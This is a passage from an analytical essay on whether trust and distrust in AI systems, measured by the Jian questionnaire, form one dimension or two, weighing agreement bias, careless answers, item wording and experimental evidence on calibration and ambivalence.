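The effect of agreement bias depends on how large h is relative to a, so the bias distorts the results more when people all rate the same system, because their attitudes differ less.

The explanation also affects how to score the scale. In the example, the single attitude accounts for 81% of the variance in the average of the seven trust items, and agreement bias accounts for most of the rest. In the combined score, bias in the trust items mostly cancels out bias in the reverse-scored distrust items, and the attitude accounts for 96% of the variance. So if agreement bias causes the second factor, a combined score is better than separate trust and distrust scores.

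### Careless answers

Schmitt and Stults describe a careless respondent who reads a few items, works out what the questionnaire is about and answers the rest in the same way, rather than at random. Their example is a student who thinks a teacher is above average and marks 4 out of 5 for every statement, including those that criticize the teacher.

The Jian scale begins with the distrust items, so a careless user of a good system might give a 1 to "The system is deceptive" and then to every other item, including "The system is reliable". That person would look like a newcomer with neither trust nor distrust. A careless user of a bad system might give every item a 6 and appear to have high trust and high distrust. These are the two combinations that people cite as evidence for a second dimension.

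Schmitt and Stults simulated 400 people answering 30 items, of which 4, 8 or 12 were reversed (worded in the opposite direction from the rest). When 5% of the simulated people overlooked the reversal, the reversed items had only begun to cluster. At 10%, these items typically defined the first factor, and at 15%, all the reversed items loaded on it. The results were much the same for each of the three sets of correlations used in the simulation.

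Woods (2006), in *Careless Responding to Reverse-Worded Items*, did the same for confirmatory factor analysis. The simulated questionnaire had 23 yes-or-no items that all measured one attitude. Ten of them (43%) were reversed, a similar share to the Jian scale's five out of 12. The careless respondents gave the opposite of their real answer to all ten. The results below are averages over 1,000 simulated samples of 1,000 people each, with the reversed items reverse-scored.

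| Careless respondents | CFI, one factor | CFI, two factors | Factor correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | .96 | .99 | .83 |
| 10% | .91 | .97 | .70 |
| 20% | .82 | .97 | .48 |
| 30% | .76 | .99 | .30 |

If 10% of respondents are careless, a researcher using the usual cut-off of .95 would reject the correct model and accept the wrong one. The factor correlation of .70 is close to what Wright and colleagues found in their 91 first questionnaires.

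Both simulations show only what could happen, as Schmitt and Stults stress. In *Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure*, Kam (2019) analyzed real answers to a personality questionnaire and found that careless respondents distorted the loadings and made it harder to recover the factors that theory predicts. So carelessness can hide real factors as well as create false ones.

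Two studies provide some evidence of how carelessly people answered the Jian scale. Wright and colleagues removed questionnaires that were contradictory, gave the same answer to all 12 items, or were completed in under six seconds or unusually fast. In five of their six experiments, this removed only 6 of 296 questionnaires, or 2%. In the sixth it removed 95 of 308, but some of those were incomplete or came from staff standing in for missing participants. The second factor was still there after these removals. Scharowski and colleagues included two items that told people which answer to choose, and asked them at the end about the quality of their own data. They removed only six of 1,500 people for poor data quality.

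Blatant carelessness therefore probably doesn't explain the second factor. Milder forms are harder to rule out, because someone can pass an attention check and still skim the next page. Time pressure may make this worse, and researchers often give people the Jian scale between trials of a demanding task. Schmitt and Stults cite a 1967 study in which people answered a personality questionnaire at different speeds. When they had to hurry, the largest factor almost completely separated the items by direction, but with less pressure this factor was only the sixth largest.

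Lack of effort is one explanation for inconsistent answers. IEA's *To Mix or Not to Mix Positively and Negatively Worded Items* (2024) describes another, which is that some people lack the reading skills to cope with a mixture of favourable and unfavourable statements. The Jian scale's distrust items include "underhanded" and "injurious", which are harder words than "reliable".

### Strongly worded items

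Items worded as extreme statements can also produce a second factor, because few people agree with them. A person with a moderate opinion rejects strong statements on both sides, so rejecting one doesn't mean accepting its opposite. Paul Spector and colleagues described this effect in 1997 in *When two factors don't reflect two constructs*, which Woods cites.

Imagine seven people spread evenly along a single line from distrust to trust. In that order, they answer 7, 5, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 when asked whether a system is deceptive, and 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 5 and 7 when asked whether they would trust it with their lives. Each person's position on the line fully determines both answers, yet the answers correlate at only −.58. A correlation measures how well a straight line describes a relationship, and the relationship between these answers bends where both are 1. If the trust item is milder and its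 answers rise steadily from 1 to 7, the correlation is −.89.

The Jian scale is probably closer to the milder case. In the study with videos, average trust in the chatbot that worked was 4.57. If distrust answers mirrored trust answers, average distrust would have been 3.43 (8 − 4.57), but it was 2.31. For all four videos, distrust was between 1.0 and 1.2 points lower than mirroring would predict. One likely reason is that calling a system deceptive is a serious accusation, so even people who think poorly of a system hesitate to do it. This pushes many answers about good systems down to 1, where they can't fall further as trust rises. It can't be the whole explanation, though, since average distrust of the failing systems was nearly 5.

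### The order of the items

Weijters and colleagues compare three ways to arrange a questionnaire: scattering the favourable and unfavourable items among unrelated ones, alternating them, or putting all of one kind before all of the other, as the Jian scale does. They expect carelessness to do the most harm in the last arrangement, because a run of similar items leads people to assume that the next will be similar too. They expect agreement bias to be about the same in all three.

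The order of the items can also change which evidence people think of. People remember moments that match the question, such as talkative moments when asked about being talkative. Weijters and colleagues call this confirmation bias and expect the first item to influence later answers. People who first read "The system is deceptive" should therefore remember times when the system misled them, which would raise distrust and lower trust.

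Gutzwiller and colleagues found a bias in the opposite direction, concluding that the original Jian scale is skewed toward positive ratings. They also found that at least 100 reports had used the scale unaltered. The bias matters for judging whether people trust a system too much, but much less for the dispute over dimensions. A bias that moves everyone's answers by the same amount changes the averages but not the correlations. To produce a second factor, it would have to affect some people more than others.

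People might also repeat the number they gave to the previous item. The fifth and sixth items allow a rough check, because they are next to each other but belong to different sets. Given their correlations with other items in the data from Wright and colleagues, we would expect these two to correlate at about −.40. They actually correlate at −.39, so there is no sign that being next to each other made the answers more alike.

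### The same dispute over other questionnaires

Psychologists have argued about second factors like this one for decades. On self-esteem questionnaires, people rate statements that express either high or low self-esteem. The one-factor model often fits badly, and some researchers have proposed that positive and negative self-esteem are separate. Others keep one kind of self-esteem and add a factor for the wording. Weijters and colleagues write that the statistics often can't distinguish these models, and that the best-fitting one can differ between studies that use the same questionnaire.

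Critics of the F-scale, a 1950 measure of authoritarian personality, suspected that it mainly measured a habit of agreeing, so they wrote a version with the statements reversed. Scores on the two versions correlated at only .20, according to Schmitt and Stults. When researchers did the same with the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, scores on the two versions matched closely. Reversing the items doesn't always cause trouble, so each questionnaire has to be tested separately.

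Woods describes three social anxiety questionnaires for which two factors, with the items split by wording, fitted better than one. On all three, the straightforward items were more strongly related to other measures of social anxiety than the reversed items were. Wright and colleagues found a similar pattern among 20 people who worked with a software agent. The number of errors people thought the agent made was significantly related to their trust in all four scenarios, but to their distrust in only one. Wright and colleagues take this as evidence that distrust is a separate attitude. The anxiety results suggest another possibility, that reversed items are poorer measures of the same thing.

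Another example comes from research on trust in politicians. *Trust, mistrust and distrust*, a blog post, examines a survey with separate items for the three attitudes. One of the mistrust items is favourable ("In general, politicians are open about their decisions"), and it loads with the trust items instead of the other mistrust items. The post suggests that agreement bias may be the cause. But this is a single item, and agreeing that politicians are open may just be a way of expressing trust in them.

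### How defenders of two dimensions reply

The Jian scale states distrust directly, as in "The system is deceptive," so a hasty reader can't mistake a distrust item for a trust item by missing a "not." This removes one source of error, but agreement bias affects any statement, and Schmitt and Stults include opposites such as "happy" and "sad" among the items that careless people get wrong.

Scharowski and colleagues accept that wording could explain their two factors. They note that scales for usability and for the look of websites have shown false factors, and that researchers in those areas rejected separate scores because they had no theoretical reason for them. They argue that there is a theoretical reason for separate scores in the case of trust, and that the structure of an attitude is ultimately a question for theory, not statistics.

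A good theory makes a second attitude more plausible before anyone looks at the data, but it doesn't help to interpret the factors, because the theory and the wording explanation predict the same division of the 12 items. Trust isn't unusual in having such a theory, since researchers have also proposed two kinds of self-esteem. The calculation with agreement bias shows that the combined score is the better measure in that case. This contradicts the claim by Scharowski and colleagues that their advice on scoring stands even though their study is not the final verdict on dimensions.

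Scharowski and colleagues also use people's moods as evidence that trust and distrust are separate. Positive feelings correlated at .41 with trust and −.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated at −.32 with trust and .46 with distrust. If trust and distrust were one attitude, the two correlations in each pair should be equal in size. But people who give high answers to the Jian scale probably give high answers to the mood questionnaire too, which would raise all four correlations. Subtracting .12 from the correlations for positive feelings gives .29 and −.29, and subtracting .07 from those for negative feelings gives −.39 and .39. A modest agreement bias could therefore produce the entire difference in size within each pair.

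### A difference in topic

The two factors may come more from the items' subject matter than from their positive or negative wording. The distrust items are mostly about deception and harm, while the trust items are mostly about dependability. People could have one opinion about whether a system is honest and another about whether it works, each ranging from bad to good. There would then be two real dimensions, perceived honesty and perceived dependability, rather than trust and distrust.

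The eighth item, "The system has integrity", is favourable but has a moral subject. If subject decided the factors, it should group with the distrust items. In the data from Wright and colleagues, however, it has a loading of .89 on the trust factor, and its average correlation with the distrust items is −.38, slightly weaker than the −.41 for all trust items. This counts against subject as the explanation, unless people take a machine's "integrity" to mean that it is in good working order. That reading does not apply to a shop, yet Rusk's online shoppers also rated a shop's integrity more in line with its competence than with its deceit.

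Other results suggest that the subject of the items does matter. The distrust item about harmful outcomes is partly about how well the system works, and it has the strongest average correlation with the trust items (−.46, against −.32 to −.45 for the other four). The TAIGHA items all have the same subject, which may be why trust and distrust have a corrected correlation of about −.85 on that scale, against −.55 among people who filled in the Jian scale after the same video. By the formula above, agreement bias alone would have to be 29% as strong as the attitude to explain the result for the videos, but only 8% as strong for the health advice. A difference in subject is a simpler explanation than such a large difference in how readily people agree with items, though the people who read health advice may also have varied more in their attitudes.

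### Tests that could decide

To separate direction from attitude, researchers could use four kinds of items, with trust and distrust each affirmed and denied.

| Item | Two attitudes: measures | One attitude with agreement bias: groups with |
|---|---|---|
| I trust the system | Trust | Favourable items |
| I do not trust the system | Trust, reversed | Unfavourable items |
| I distrust the system | Distrust | Unfavourable items |
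| I do not distrust the system | Distrust, reversed | Favourable items |

If people had one attitude and an agreement bias, the numbers from the earlier calculation would give a correlation of −.5 between "I trust the system" and "I do not trust the system", and .7 between "I trust the system" and "I do not distrust the system". If they had two attitudes that correlate at −.71 and no agreement bias, the same two correlations would be −.7 and .5. The Jian scale has no items with "not" wording like these, so its 12 items cannot be used to make this comparison.

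A practical weakness of the test is that "I do not distrust the system" is awkward, and researchers would need to exclude people who misread it. Woods cites research on descriptions of managers in which similar denied opposites, such as "He is not passive", seemed to be the least valid kind of item. To test whether the factors reflect what the items are about, researchers could add "The system is honest" and "The system is unreliable". If subject matter determines the factors, "honest" should load on one factor with "deceptive", and "unreliable" on the other with "reliable", with opposite signs in each pair.

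Changing the order of the items is easier. If mixing the trust and distrust items brings the factor correlation closer to −1, careless reading helped produce the second factor. If the correlation stays the same, agreement bias and a real second attitude both remain possible. Scharowski and colleagues varied the order of the other questionnaires but always gave the Jian scale first, and they don't report whether they varied the order of its items.

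Researchers can also measure agreement bias separately. Weijters and colleagues average people's answers to many statements on unrelated subjects, since someone who agrees with most of them is probably agreeing out of habit. They included this average in a model for two studies, one of self-esteem with 306 British adults and one of optimism with 595 Americans. A trust researcher could add such statements to any survey.

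A model with a separate wording factor needs no new items. In its simplest form, one attitude influences all 12 answers and a separate tendency raises every answer equally. This version has 53 degrees of freedom, the same as the two-factor model, so researchers can compare the two directly. Neither Scharowski and colleagues nor *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* tested such a model. Excluding careless answers is the only one of these checks that either Scharowski and colleagues or Wright and colleagues carried out.

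The two models predict slightly different correlations for items with weak loadings, and these predictions can be roughly checked because Wright and colleagues publish all 66 correlations between the items. "I am familiar with the system" has an average correlation of −.38 with the distrust items. The two-attitude model predicts about −.32 and the agreement-bias model about −.26, so this item favours two attitudes. "I am wary of the system" has an average correlation of −.32 with the trust items. The two-attitude model predicts about −.37 and the agreement-bias model about −.34, so this item slightly favours agreement bias. A full comparison would fit both models to all 12 items at once.

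## Whether trust and distrust have different causes and effects, and occur together

If distrust is only the reverse of trust, anything that raises trust should lower distrust by the same amount, and anything more common with trust should be less common with distrust to the same degree. Researchers who favour two dimensions have found many exceptions, but most of these exceptions can also be explained with only one dimension.

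### The mirror-image test

Suppose a developer adds sources to a chatbot's answers and average trust goes up by half a point. On the one-dimension model, average distrust should go down by half a point. Correlations should mirror each other too, apart from a small correction for random error:

correlation with distrust = −correlation with trust × √(reliability of distrust score / reliability of trust score)

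Scharowski and colleagues found reliabilities of .88 for distrust and .94 for trust. If the two are opposite ends of one dimension, distrust's correlation with any other variable should have the opposite sign to trust's and be .97 times its size (the square root of .88/.94). For example, if trust correlates at .40 with how often people use a chatbot, distrust should correlate with it at −.39.

A clear departure from the mirror image shows that the two scores aren't exact opposites, but not why. Agreement bias, differences in topic and strongly worded items can all cause such a departure. Take again the seven people spread evenly along a single line from distrust to trust, who are asked whether a system is deceptive and whether they would trust it with their lives. An improvement that moves someone from the first position to the fourth lowers distrust from 7 to 1 but leaves trust at 1. An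 improvement that moves someone from the fourth position to the seventh raises trust from 1 to 7 but leaves distrust at 1. A researcher would probably conclude that the two improvements act on separate attitudes, even though both move people along the same line.

The researcher could find out by testing each improvement on people whose initial opinions differ. If trust and distrust are one dimension, the first improvement should also raise trust among people who start out neutral. If it acts only on distrust, it shouldn't raise their trust.

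### Website features and remembered incidents

Much of the research on causes comes from online shopping. Ou and Sia (2010), in *Consumer trust and distrust*, found that particular website design features affect trust and distrust differently, and concluded that the two are separate concepts. *To trust or to distrust, that is the question* (2009) illustrates the idea with two hypothetical shopping sites and two features: useful extra information and a guarantee that every link works. Buyers expect links to work, so working links may prevent distrust without building much trust, while extra information gives them a reason to buy.

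This is plausible, but the example of the seven people on a single line showed the same pattern. Repairing the links improves a site from bad to ordinary, and adding information improves it from ordinary to good.

Yang, Sia and Ou (2015), in *Identify the antecedents of distrust in a website*, surveyed 283 people and traced distrust to a site's apparent malevolence and incompetence. Those impressions came from the interface, a lack of guarantees and a lack of recognition by third parties. Two of these three causes are the absence of familiar reasons for trust. Since the model covers only distrust, it can't show that trust has different causes.

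Other researchers ask people to recall times when they trusted or distrusted something. In *Trust and distrust on the web*, internet users connected distrust mainly with design problems such as pop-ups and complicated layouts, and trust mainly with reviews and friends' recommendations. Thielsch, Meeßen and Hertel (2018), in *Trust and distrust in information systems at the workplace*, interviewed 30 professionals about the software that gives them information for decisions at work. Unreliability made up 52% of the reasons people gave for distrust, while reliability made up 25% of the reasons for trust. Built-in controls, such as automatic checks of an address, made up 15% of the reasons for trust, but missing controls made up 2% of the reasons for distrust.

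These lists differ partly because people mention what they notice. People rarely explain their trust in a website by saying that it had no pop-ups, and few notice that a program lacks an address check. A cause can therefore appear on only one list even if it affects trust and distrust equally.

### Experiments on causes

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides what changes. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reports two that are well suited to the question, one varying how well AI systems perform and the other varying their integrity. If Hardin is right that distrust is mainly about intentions, poor performance should mostly lower trust and poor integrity should mostly raise distrust. But the study reports only scores that combine trust and distrust, which fell substantially in both experiments. For an AI assistant that helps people choose a phone plan, the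 score fell by 1.9 standard deviations when performance was poor and 2.5 when integrity was poor.

A later experiment in the same study used a short form of the Jian scale with three trust items ("I am confident", "reliable" and "I can trust") and no distrust items. People still gave significantly lower ratings when the assistant lacked integrity. So bad intentions reduce trust, although they might increase distrust even more. The data are public, so anyone could check this by calculating separate trust and distrust scores for the first two experiments.

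Scharowski and colleagues' videos also varied whether the system worked and whether it was a chatbot or a car. Whether the system worked changed trust and distrust by almost the same amount, but the type of system changed distrust more than trust. Averaged over working and failing systems, trust was 0.2 points lower for the car than for the chatbot, while distrust was almost 0.4 points higher. With nearly 3,000 questionnaires, the difference between those two changes is probably too large to be chance.

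Participants rated the car as much riskier than the chatbot (64 against 27 out of 100), so danger may increase distrust more than it reduces trust. However, one of the five distrust items is about "a harmful or injurious outcome", which people would more naturally fear from a car than from a chatbot that gets the size of a number wrong. If this raised the car's score on that item by 0.8 points, it would explain the whole difference in distrust.

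### The Army experiment on transparency

Wright and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than their data allow. They studied 20 people who worked with a software agent that explained itself to a different extent in each of four scenarios.

| Scenario | Trust | Distrust | Distrust reversed (8 − distrust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives no reasons | 4.67 | 2.42 | 5.58 |
| The agent gives its reasons | 4.97 | 2.23 | 5.77 |
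| The agent also shows what it inferred from the person's input | 5.16 | 2.14 | 5.86 |
| The person completes the missing reasons | 4.50 | 2.55 | 5.45 |

Wright and colleagues found a significant interaction between scenario and type of score (F = 3.07, p < .05), which they treat as evidence for scoring trust and distrust separately. The interaction means that trust and distrust didn't change in parallel from one scenario to the next. This would also happen if they were opposites, because one would rise when the other fell. When the distrust scores are reversed, the two sets of scores rise and fall together, with a correlation above .99 across the four scenarios.

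The interaction test checks whether the gap between trust and distrust, T − D, changes from scenario to scenario. The combined score is a constant plus (7T − 5D) / 12, which is nearly the same quantity, so testing it gave almost the same result (F = 3.18). To find evidence of a second dimension, Wright and colleagues would have had to reverse the distrust scores before testing for an interaction. Distrust changed only about 60% as much as trust, but with 20 people that difference could easily be due to chance.

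### Feelings

Lewicki, McAllister and Bies expected trust to go with hope and distrust with fear. The mood questionnaire that Scharowski and colleagues gave participants provides some support for this. They also measured situational trust, meaning trust in the system in the situation shown. The middle column below shows what the formula above predicts if distrust is trust reversed.

| Other measure | Correlation with trust | Predicted correlation with distrust | Actual correlation with distrust |
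|---|---|---|---|
| Situational trust | .85 | −.82 | −.78 |
| Positive feelings | .41 | −.40 | −.17 |
| Negative feelings | −.32 | .31 | .46 |

Situational trust is related almost equally strongly to trust and distrust, in opposite directions. Positive feelings, however, are more closely related to trust, and negative feelings to distrust. One general attitude can't produce both of these patterns by itself, even if the trust items measure it better than the distrust items do, but it could if people also had a modest tendency to agree with items regardless of their content.

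Comparing the averages for each video can avoid agreement bias, which should be about the same in every large group. On a scale from 1 to 5, negative feelings were 0.81 points higher for the failing car than for the working one, and 0.41 points higher for the failing chatbot than for the working one. If negative feelings had a special connection with distrust, distrust should also have risen more for the car. It rose less, by 2.05 points for the car and 2.50 for the chatbot, though two systems are too few to establish whether such a connection exists.

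### Brain activity

In *What Does the Brain Tell Us About Trust and Distrust?*, Dimoka (2010) scanned people's brains while they dealt with online sellers and found that trust and distrust activate different areas. According to Scharowski and colleagues, the areas for trust are linked to reward, prediction and uncertainty, and those for distrust are linked to intense emotion and fear of loss.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because different areas of the brain could respond to the two ends of a single attitude. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room is cold and the air conditioning when it is hot. These are different machines in different places, even though temperature is one dimension.

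Dimoka's design does allow a better test. It used four seller profiles, one for each combination of high or low trust and high or low distrust. If trust and distrust were one dimension, the seller high in both and the seller low in both would fall in the middle. So if brain activity or the prices people pay differ between these two sellers, position on that dimension can't explain the difference. But a profile with reasons for both attitudes probably also contains more information than one with reasons for neither, and people may respond to that.

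Dimoka also looked at price premiums, the extra amount that buyers will pay a particular seller. According to Moody, Lowry and Galletta's *It's Complicated* (2015), only the measures of distrust predicted these premiums significantly. This fits the view that trust and distrust are two dimensions. But if they are strongly correlated, one set of items can be significant when the other isn't just because it measures the same attitude slightly better.

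### Effects at work

Research on the effects of distrust is scarce. Only four of the 77 studies that Distel, Engelke and Querfurth (2021) reviewed in *Trusting me, Trusting you* deal with distrust in technology. A 2006 study of online banking by Benamati, Serva and Fuller compared the effects of trust and distrust on users, and Visser and colleagues cite it as evidence that the two are separate dimensions.

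In their second study, Thielsch and colleagues asked 109 people to remember a situation in which they trusted an information system at work, and 70 others to remember a situation in which they distrusted such a system. Each group then rated its trust or distrust, the system and the consequences.

| Other rating | Correlation with trust | Correlation with distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the system | .72 | −.41 |
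| Credibility of its information | .63 | −.39 |
| Suitable amount of information | .36 | −.37 |
| Support when problems occur | .31 | −.10 |
| Own performance | .58 | −.08 |
| Well-being | .57 | −.22 |
| Stress | −.36 | .00 |
| Use of the system afterwards | .31 | −.34 |

Thielsch and colleagues conclude that trust and distrust are "somewhat distinct", though reliability and credibility were the most important predictors of both. They point out that support is significantly related to trust (.31) but not to distrust (−.10). With groups this small, those two values don't differ significantly in size. The corresponding difference for performance is much too large to be due to chance.

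This probably reflects the performance ratings more than distrust itself. In situations of trust, performance also correlated at .68 with the system's reliability and at .69 with satisfaction afterwards, compared with only .20 and .21 in situations of distrust. So when people remembered distrusting a system, their performance was only weakly related to the system in general.

A possible reason comes from the interviews in the first study, where 30 of 101 statements about the consequences of distrust were about finding another way to do the task. Someone who has gone back to a paper file can work well or badly whatever the software is like. Distrust could then be the low end of trust, with performance depending on the system only while people use it. The distrust events people recalled were also older. Only 15% had happened within the past week, compared with about half of the trust events.

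No participant rated both trust and distrust, so the study can't show whether a person's distrust predicts anything that their trust doesn't.

### Does distrust improve predictions?

Moody and colleagues measured trust and distrust in the same people. They showed 513 students screenshots of an online shop selling a pack of batteries. The screenshots came in eight versions, some with spelling mistakes, hostile customer reviews or a picture of the wrong product. The students rated the shop's competence, benevolence and integrity, as well as its incompetence, malevolence and deceit. They also reported their intentions, such as whether they would buy from the shop and give it personal information.

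To predict these intentions, Moody and colleagues first used only the differences between opposite ratings, such as competence minus incompetence. This forces the two ratings in a pair to have equal and opposite effects, as the mirror-image test requires. The three differences explained 74.0% of the variance in intentions. Letting all six ratings have separate effects raised this to 74.7%. (The F-values in the same tables imply that the real improvement was even smaller.)

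Moody and colleagues treat the improvement as support for two dimensions, and observe that distrust tended to have stronger effects. But competence (.44) and incompetence (−.51) had nearly equal and opposite weights, as did benevolence (.17) and malevolence (−.22). Neither integrity (.14) nor deceit (−.03) had a significant weight. If a second attitude affected intentions, its effect was too small to matter much in practice.

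*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* supports the same conclusion. In its third experiment, 182 people filled in either the full Jian scale or the three-item form, which has no distrust items, and then said whether they intended to follow the AI assistant's recommendation. After allowing for age, education and other differences, the full scale predicted intentions with a weight of .83 and the short form with .75. In the fourth experiment, with 180 people, the short form did slightly better than the full scale. Leaving out the distrust items therefore made little difference to how well the scale predicted intentions.

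The comparison somewhat favours the trust items. The three items were chosen partly because answers to them correlated with intentions in the first two experiments, and the questions about intentions are also favourable statements, such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". Distrust might also have more effect on the precautions people take than on whether they use a system at all.

A distrust score that adds nothing to a prediction isn't evidence of a separate attitude either. When a model uses trust and distrust together to predict something else, the standardized weight for distrust is

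weight = (r_D − φ × r_T) / (1 − φ²)

Here r_T and r_D are the correlations of trust and distrust with the outcome, and φ is the correlation between trust and distrust. Suppose r_T is .40, r_D is −.22 and φ is −.55. The weight is 0, because −.22 − (−.55 × .40) = 0. Distrust is related to the outcome but adds nothing to the prediction from trust. One would expect this if the distrust items were a poorer measure of the same attitude. The weight is even harder to interpret when the outcome measure is weak. For example, Yamani and colleagues found that the Jian scale is only weakly related to a second trust questionnaire, which covers a system's performance, process and purpose.

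### What counts as coexistence

Showing that trust and distrust occur together requires separate evidence that one person has both high trust in and high distrust of the same system, for the same task and at the same time.

Most cases in the literature don't meet all these conditions. Moody and colleagues describe a buyer who thinks a seller is well-meaning because of good customer ratings, but incompetent because of mistakes in the product description. This buyer trusts one quality of the seller and distrusts another. They also cite Komiak and Benbasat, who found in 2008 that users both trusted and distrusted product recommendation software during an online purchase. But these users may have trusted the software at the start and distrusted it only after it recommended something unsuitable.

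Even Moody and colleagues expect buyers to form one overall judgment of each of a seller's qualities, based on the worst failure, so a buyer wouldn't see the same seller as both competent and incompetent. On their view, if a package goes to the right address but the product arrives broken, the buyer won't think the seller is mostly competent. Trust and distrust would then coexist only when the buyer judges different qualities differently, which a defender of one dimension could describe with a separate scale from distrust to trust for each quality.

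### Measuring ambivalence

Ambivalence means having contradictory attitudes of similar strength toward the same thing. Researchers can ask people directly whether they feel torn, or calculate ambivalence from separate positive and negative ratings. A common formula in attitude research is

ambivalence = (P + N) / 2 − |P − N|

where P is the positive rating and N the negative one. The chatbot user with 6 for trust and 6 for distrust gets an ambivalence score of 6. Someone with 6 for trust and 2 for distrust gets 0, and the newcomer with 2.4 and 1 gets 0.3. However, someone who answers 4 to everything because they have no opinion gets 4, and someone who agrees with every statement gets the highest score of all. A direct question about feeling torn is less likely to confuse these people with the chatbot user.

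Moody and colleagues measured ambivalence with its own set of questions and tried to predict it from the ratings of the shop. The differences between opposite ratings explained only 10.9% of its variance, and six separate ratings explained 11.9%. They then added squares and products of the ratings. For competence (C) and incompetence (I), the equation is

ambivalence = b₀ + b₁C + b₂I + b₃C² + b₄CI + b₅I²

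with similar terms for the other two pairs. Moody and colleagues plotted the results as curved surfaces, a technique called response surface analysis. The larger model explained 34.2% of the variance, and they take the results as confirmation that trust and distrust are most likely separate.

A single dimension could produce the same jump. Suppose people feel most torn when their opinion is in the middle, and less torn the closer they are to either end. If A is their position on the dimension, measured from the middle, then ambivalence is a constant minus a multiple of A². A model without squared terms can't fit this hump, so adding them should greatly improve the prediction.

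The two explanations differ on where ambivalence should be highest. If ambivalence comes from high trust and high distrust occurring together, it should rise when both rise, and the products of opposite ratings should help predict it, but none of the three products was significant. The only significant terms were incompetence and its square. The square had a negative weight, so ambivalence was highest at moderate levels of incompetence.

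The full equation supports this reading. If all six ratings start at 0, which is close to the average, raising the three favourable ratings by one unit and lowering the three unfavourable ones by one unit reduces predicted ambivalence by about 1.1. Doing the opposite reduces it by about 0.5, and raising all six by one unit increases it by about 0.2. Where signs in the published table conflict, this calculation follows the t-values. Ambivalence has a standard deviation of 1.0, so both decreases are substantial and the increase when trust and distrust are both high is small.

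The individual weights are imprecise because squares and products overlap a lot when opposite ratings are strongly correlated. Still, the students seem to have felt most ambivalent about shops that were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Moody and colleagues also found that ambivalence slightly increased people's intention to deal with the shop.

### How often people report both

Scharowski and colleagues suggest sorting users into four groups by their levels of trust and distrust, but they don't say how many of their participants had high levels of both. Their averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate. If answers to each video follow a bell curve and the correlation between trust and distrust is −.46, as calculated earlier, about 3% of the questionnaires (about 90 of 2,970) would be above the middle of the scale on both. Almost none would average 5 or more on both.

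This 3% is close to the 3.7% of chatbot users whom Sun and colleagues placed in a profile with high trust and high perceived risk. It is far from the 1998 article's suggestion that high trust with high distrust may be the most common state in complex relationships. Some of the 3% would be people who agree with most statements or who misread a few items.

On the other hand, each video showed a system that either worked or failed, so participants had little reason to both trust and distrust it. People who have used a chatbot for months and have seen it do the same task well and badly are more likely to do both. A fair way to count how many do would be to ask them about one task, such as summarizing articles, and repeat the questions a few weeks later to rule out passing moods and mistakes in answering.

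The researchers would also have to decide what to do with answers that seem to contradict each other. Wright and colleagues removed them, but this excludes people who really are ambivalent. Keeping them all would count careless people as ambivalent. Asking people to explain their answers, as Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill did with council employees, would help to distinguish ambivalent people from careless ones.

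## What a second dimension would change for calibration

If trust and distrust are one dimension, a person's attitude toward a system can be wrong in only two ways. Trust that exceeds the system's trustworthiness (overtrust) leads to misuse, which is relying on the system when it is wrong. Trust that falls short of it (undertrust) leads to disuse, which is ignoring the system when it is right. Scharowski and colleagues take this account from Lee and See. A traveller who believes every train time a chatbot gives will eventually miss a train, and one who believes none of them will waste time checking correct times.

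Trust and trustworthiness have different units, so it is hard to tell whether they match. A trust score of 4 out of 7 may be too high or too low for a system that is right 88% of the time, because no rule connects points on the scale to percentages. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, propose looking at changes instead. A researcher measures trust, makes the system better or worse, and measures trust again. Trust is warranted to the extent that the system's trustworthiness caused it, so the more trust changes, the more of it was warranted. Trust that comes from an attractive interface would stay the same, so it is unwarranted even if the system is accurate.

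By this test, people's ratings in the video study were largely warranted, because average trust and average distrust each differed by at least two points between the working and failing systems. But the test can't show whether trust was at the right level. Someone whose trust falls from 7 to 6 when a system's accuracy falls from 95% to 50% has moved in the right direction but still trusts the system too much.

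### Three users with the same score

These three invented users all have a combined score of 4.0 on the Jian scale, calculated as (7T + 5(8 − D)) / 12.

| User | Trust | Distrust | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 4 | (28 + 20) / 12 = 4.0 |
| Ben | 6 | 6.8 | (42 + 6) / 12 = 4.0 |
| Cleo | 2 | 1.2 | (14 + 34) / 12 = 4.0 |

A researcher who sees only the 4.0 would conclude that all three are equally well calibrated. If the two-dimension model is right, the three need different things. Cleo expects neither help nor harm, and would benefit from learning what the system can do. Ben expects both help and harm, so more praise of the system would not address his worries. Scharowski and colleagues similarly argue that developers should make a system more trustworthy if users lack trust, but remove whatever makes it untrustworthy if users distrust it.

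Users as extreme as Ben seem to be very rare. Milder cases are more likely. For example, a user with 5 for trust and 5.4 for distrust also scores 4.0 overall, and so does a user with 3 for trust and 2.6 for distrust.

### Warranted distrust and healthy distrust

Jacovi and colleagues define both trust and distrust. In their account, people trust a system to keep a "contract", which is any behaviour they expect from it, such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race. People distrust the system if they believe it won't keep the contract and therefore refuse to depend on it. Their distrust is warranted if the system's real inability to keep the contract caused it. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that explanations of an AI system's decisions should increase distrust in bad systems as well as trust in good ones.

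Scharowski and colleagues cite this idea as a reason to measure distrust separately. But the definitions also fit a single dimension with a neutral middle, because nobody can believe a system both will and won't keep the same contract. Jacovi and colleagues describe distrust as "trust in the negative scenario".

Peters and Visser make a stronger case for a second dimension. They argue that lowering people's trust prevents some misuse, but only because people then rely less on everything, including correct answers. To avoid both misuse and disuse, people should hold back only when relying would be wrong, so they need to find reasons not to rely. Peters and Visser want people to have "healthy distrust", which means examining a system's output critically while still being willing to use the system.

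They support this with psychology experiments in which distrust improved people's memory and creativity, and another in which trusting people accepted more misinformation. They also predict that a tool for spotting a chatbot's errors could leave users' trust unchanged or raise it, because users who can check an answer may be more willing to rely on it. A study that measured only trust might then miss the tool's effect.

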